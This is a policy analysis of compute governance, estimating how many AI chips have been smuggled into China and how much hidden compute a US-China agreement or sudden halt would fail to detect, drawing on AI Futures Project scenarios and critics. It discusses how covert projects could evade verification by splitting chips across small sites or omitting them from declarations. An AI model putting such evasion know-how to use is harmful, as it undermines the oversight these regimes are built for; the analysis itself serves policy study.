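Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have moved 660,000 H100e into China, equal to 3.3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The low end of its interval is 290,000, or 1.4%. Smugglers have therefore probably already moved a larger share of the world's compute into China than the AI Futures Project expects a state effort to keep hidden.

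The comparison shows that the low estimate depends on the United States finding most of the smuggled chips, or China declaring them, before the agreement takes effect. It isn't exact, because smugglers worked for several years under weaker controls, and their chips would be hidden from an agreement only if China left them out of its declaration.

### How much the hidden compute would matter

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to fall far behind. A commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, apparently a member of the scenario's team, said the project would have about one thirtieth of the compute that leading AI companies had before the agreement. The commenter gave a roughly 10% chance that the project would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. They were more worried about politics, and gave about a 50% chance that the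 agreement would collapse or weaken significantly by then.

Splitting the hidden chips across many small sites would make them harder to find but less useful for training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralized training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, even with AI chips.

It also cites a Plan A estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. That is a good reason to leave consumer devices out of the count for now, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better methods for training over slow connections could change this.

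Better algorithms could also make a fixed amount of hidden compute more dangerous. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter asked how an agreement could remain stable if both governments learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Either could then run it secretly on a small amount of hardware. If the compute needed for a given system halved every year, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e could do after three years what originally required 800,000.

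In its scenario, the AI Futures Project tries to limit this risk by deliberately slowing algorithmic progress and having most progress come from larger amounts of monitored compute. This helps because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. It stops helping if researchers make an unexpected breakthrough.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman questions whether governments could reach such high coverage. Plan A's supporters call the verification trustless, meaning it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence.

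Friedman also notes that many of the required verification systems don't exist yet, although the scenario has governments account for nearly all the world's compute in about three years. China's ability to build infrastructure quickly doesn't mean it would be good at disclosing military-linked work truthfully.

The objection about declarations is the most serious for the 0.1% to 1.4% estimate. Inspectors can use cameras and chip counts to confirm that a declared site still has its 50,000 chips, but to check that the original list was complete, they have to compare it with an independent estimate of the national total. Plausible estimates of China's total currently span more than a million H100e, while 1.4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was 280,000 H100e.

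### A halt without warning or cooperation

The amount a halt in China would miss depends mostly on what Beijing shares.

| Conditions | Compute missed in China, H100e |
|---|---|
| Outside analysts use public lists | about 2.25 million |
| Beijing shares its monitoring records | about 730,000, plus anything missing from the official total |
| Both governments prepare, declare and inspect | 20,000 to 280,000 |

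The middle row assumes that China's national monitoring platform still covers 72% of capacity, as it did in March 2026. The true gap may be smaller, because officials have since announced nationwide monitoring. The last row applies the AI Futures Project's percentages to the world's compute at the end of 2025.

A sudden halt would give officials no time to collect declarations, train inspectors or match serial numbers to buildings, so they would have to start with existing lists. It would also give owners less time to hide chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes the Chinese effort has a year to prepare, and a shorter period should reduce the number of chips it could divert. But that reduction would be small compared with the roughly 2 million H100e that officials would fail to locate without Beijing's help.

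Without cooperation, even the first row of the table is too optimistic. It counts 350,000 H100e as located, but foreign officials who knew the addresses would still have no authority to enter the buildings or cut the power.

AI chips are easier to count in a country that imports all of them. Analysts can use exporters' sales and shipping records and don't have to estimate factory yields or memory supplies. In China, domestic chips account for about half of the estimated total.

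If an importing country has received 200,000 chips and inspectors find 190,000, then 10,000 are unaccounted for. If the exporter recorded serial numbers, the inspectors can also tell which ones. In the Megaspeed case, the gap was about 50,000 chips.

The count can still be wrong if smugglers bring in chips or owners send some abroad. The importing country's government would have to report exports as well as imports, because otherwise a chip sent to China would look the same in the records as one hidden at home.
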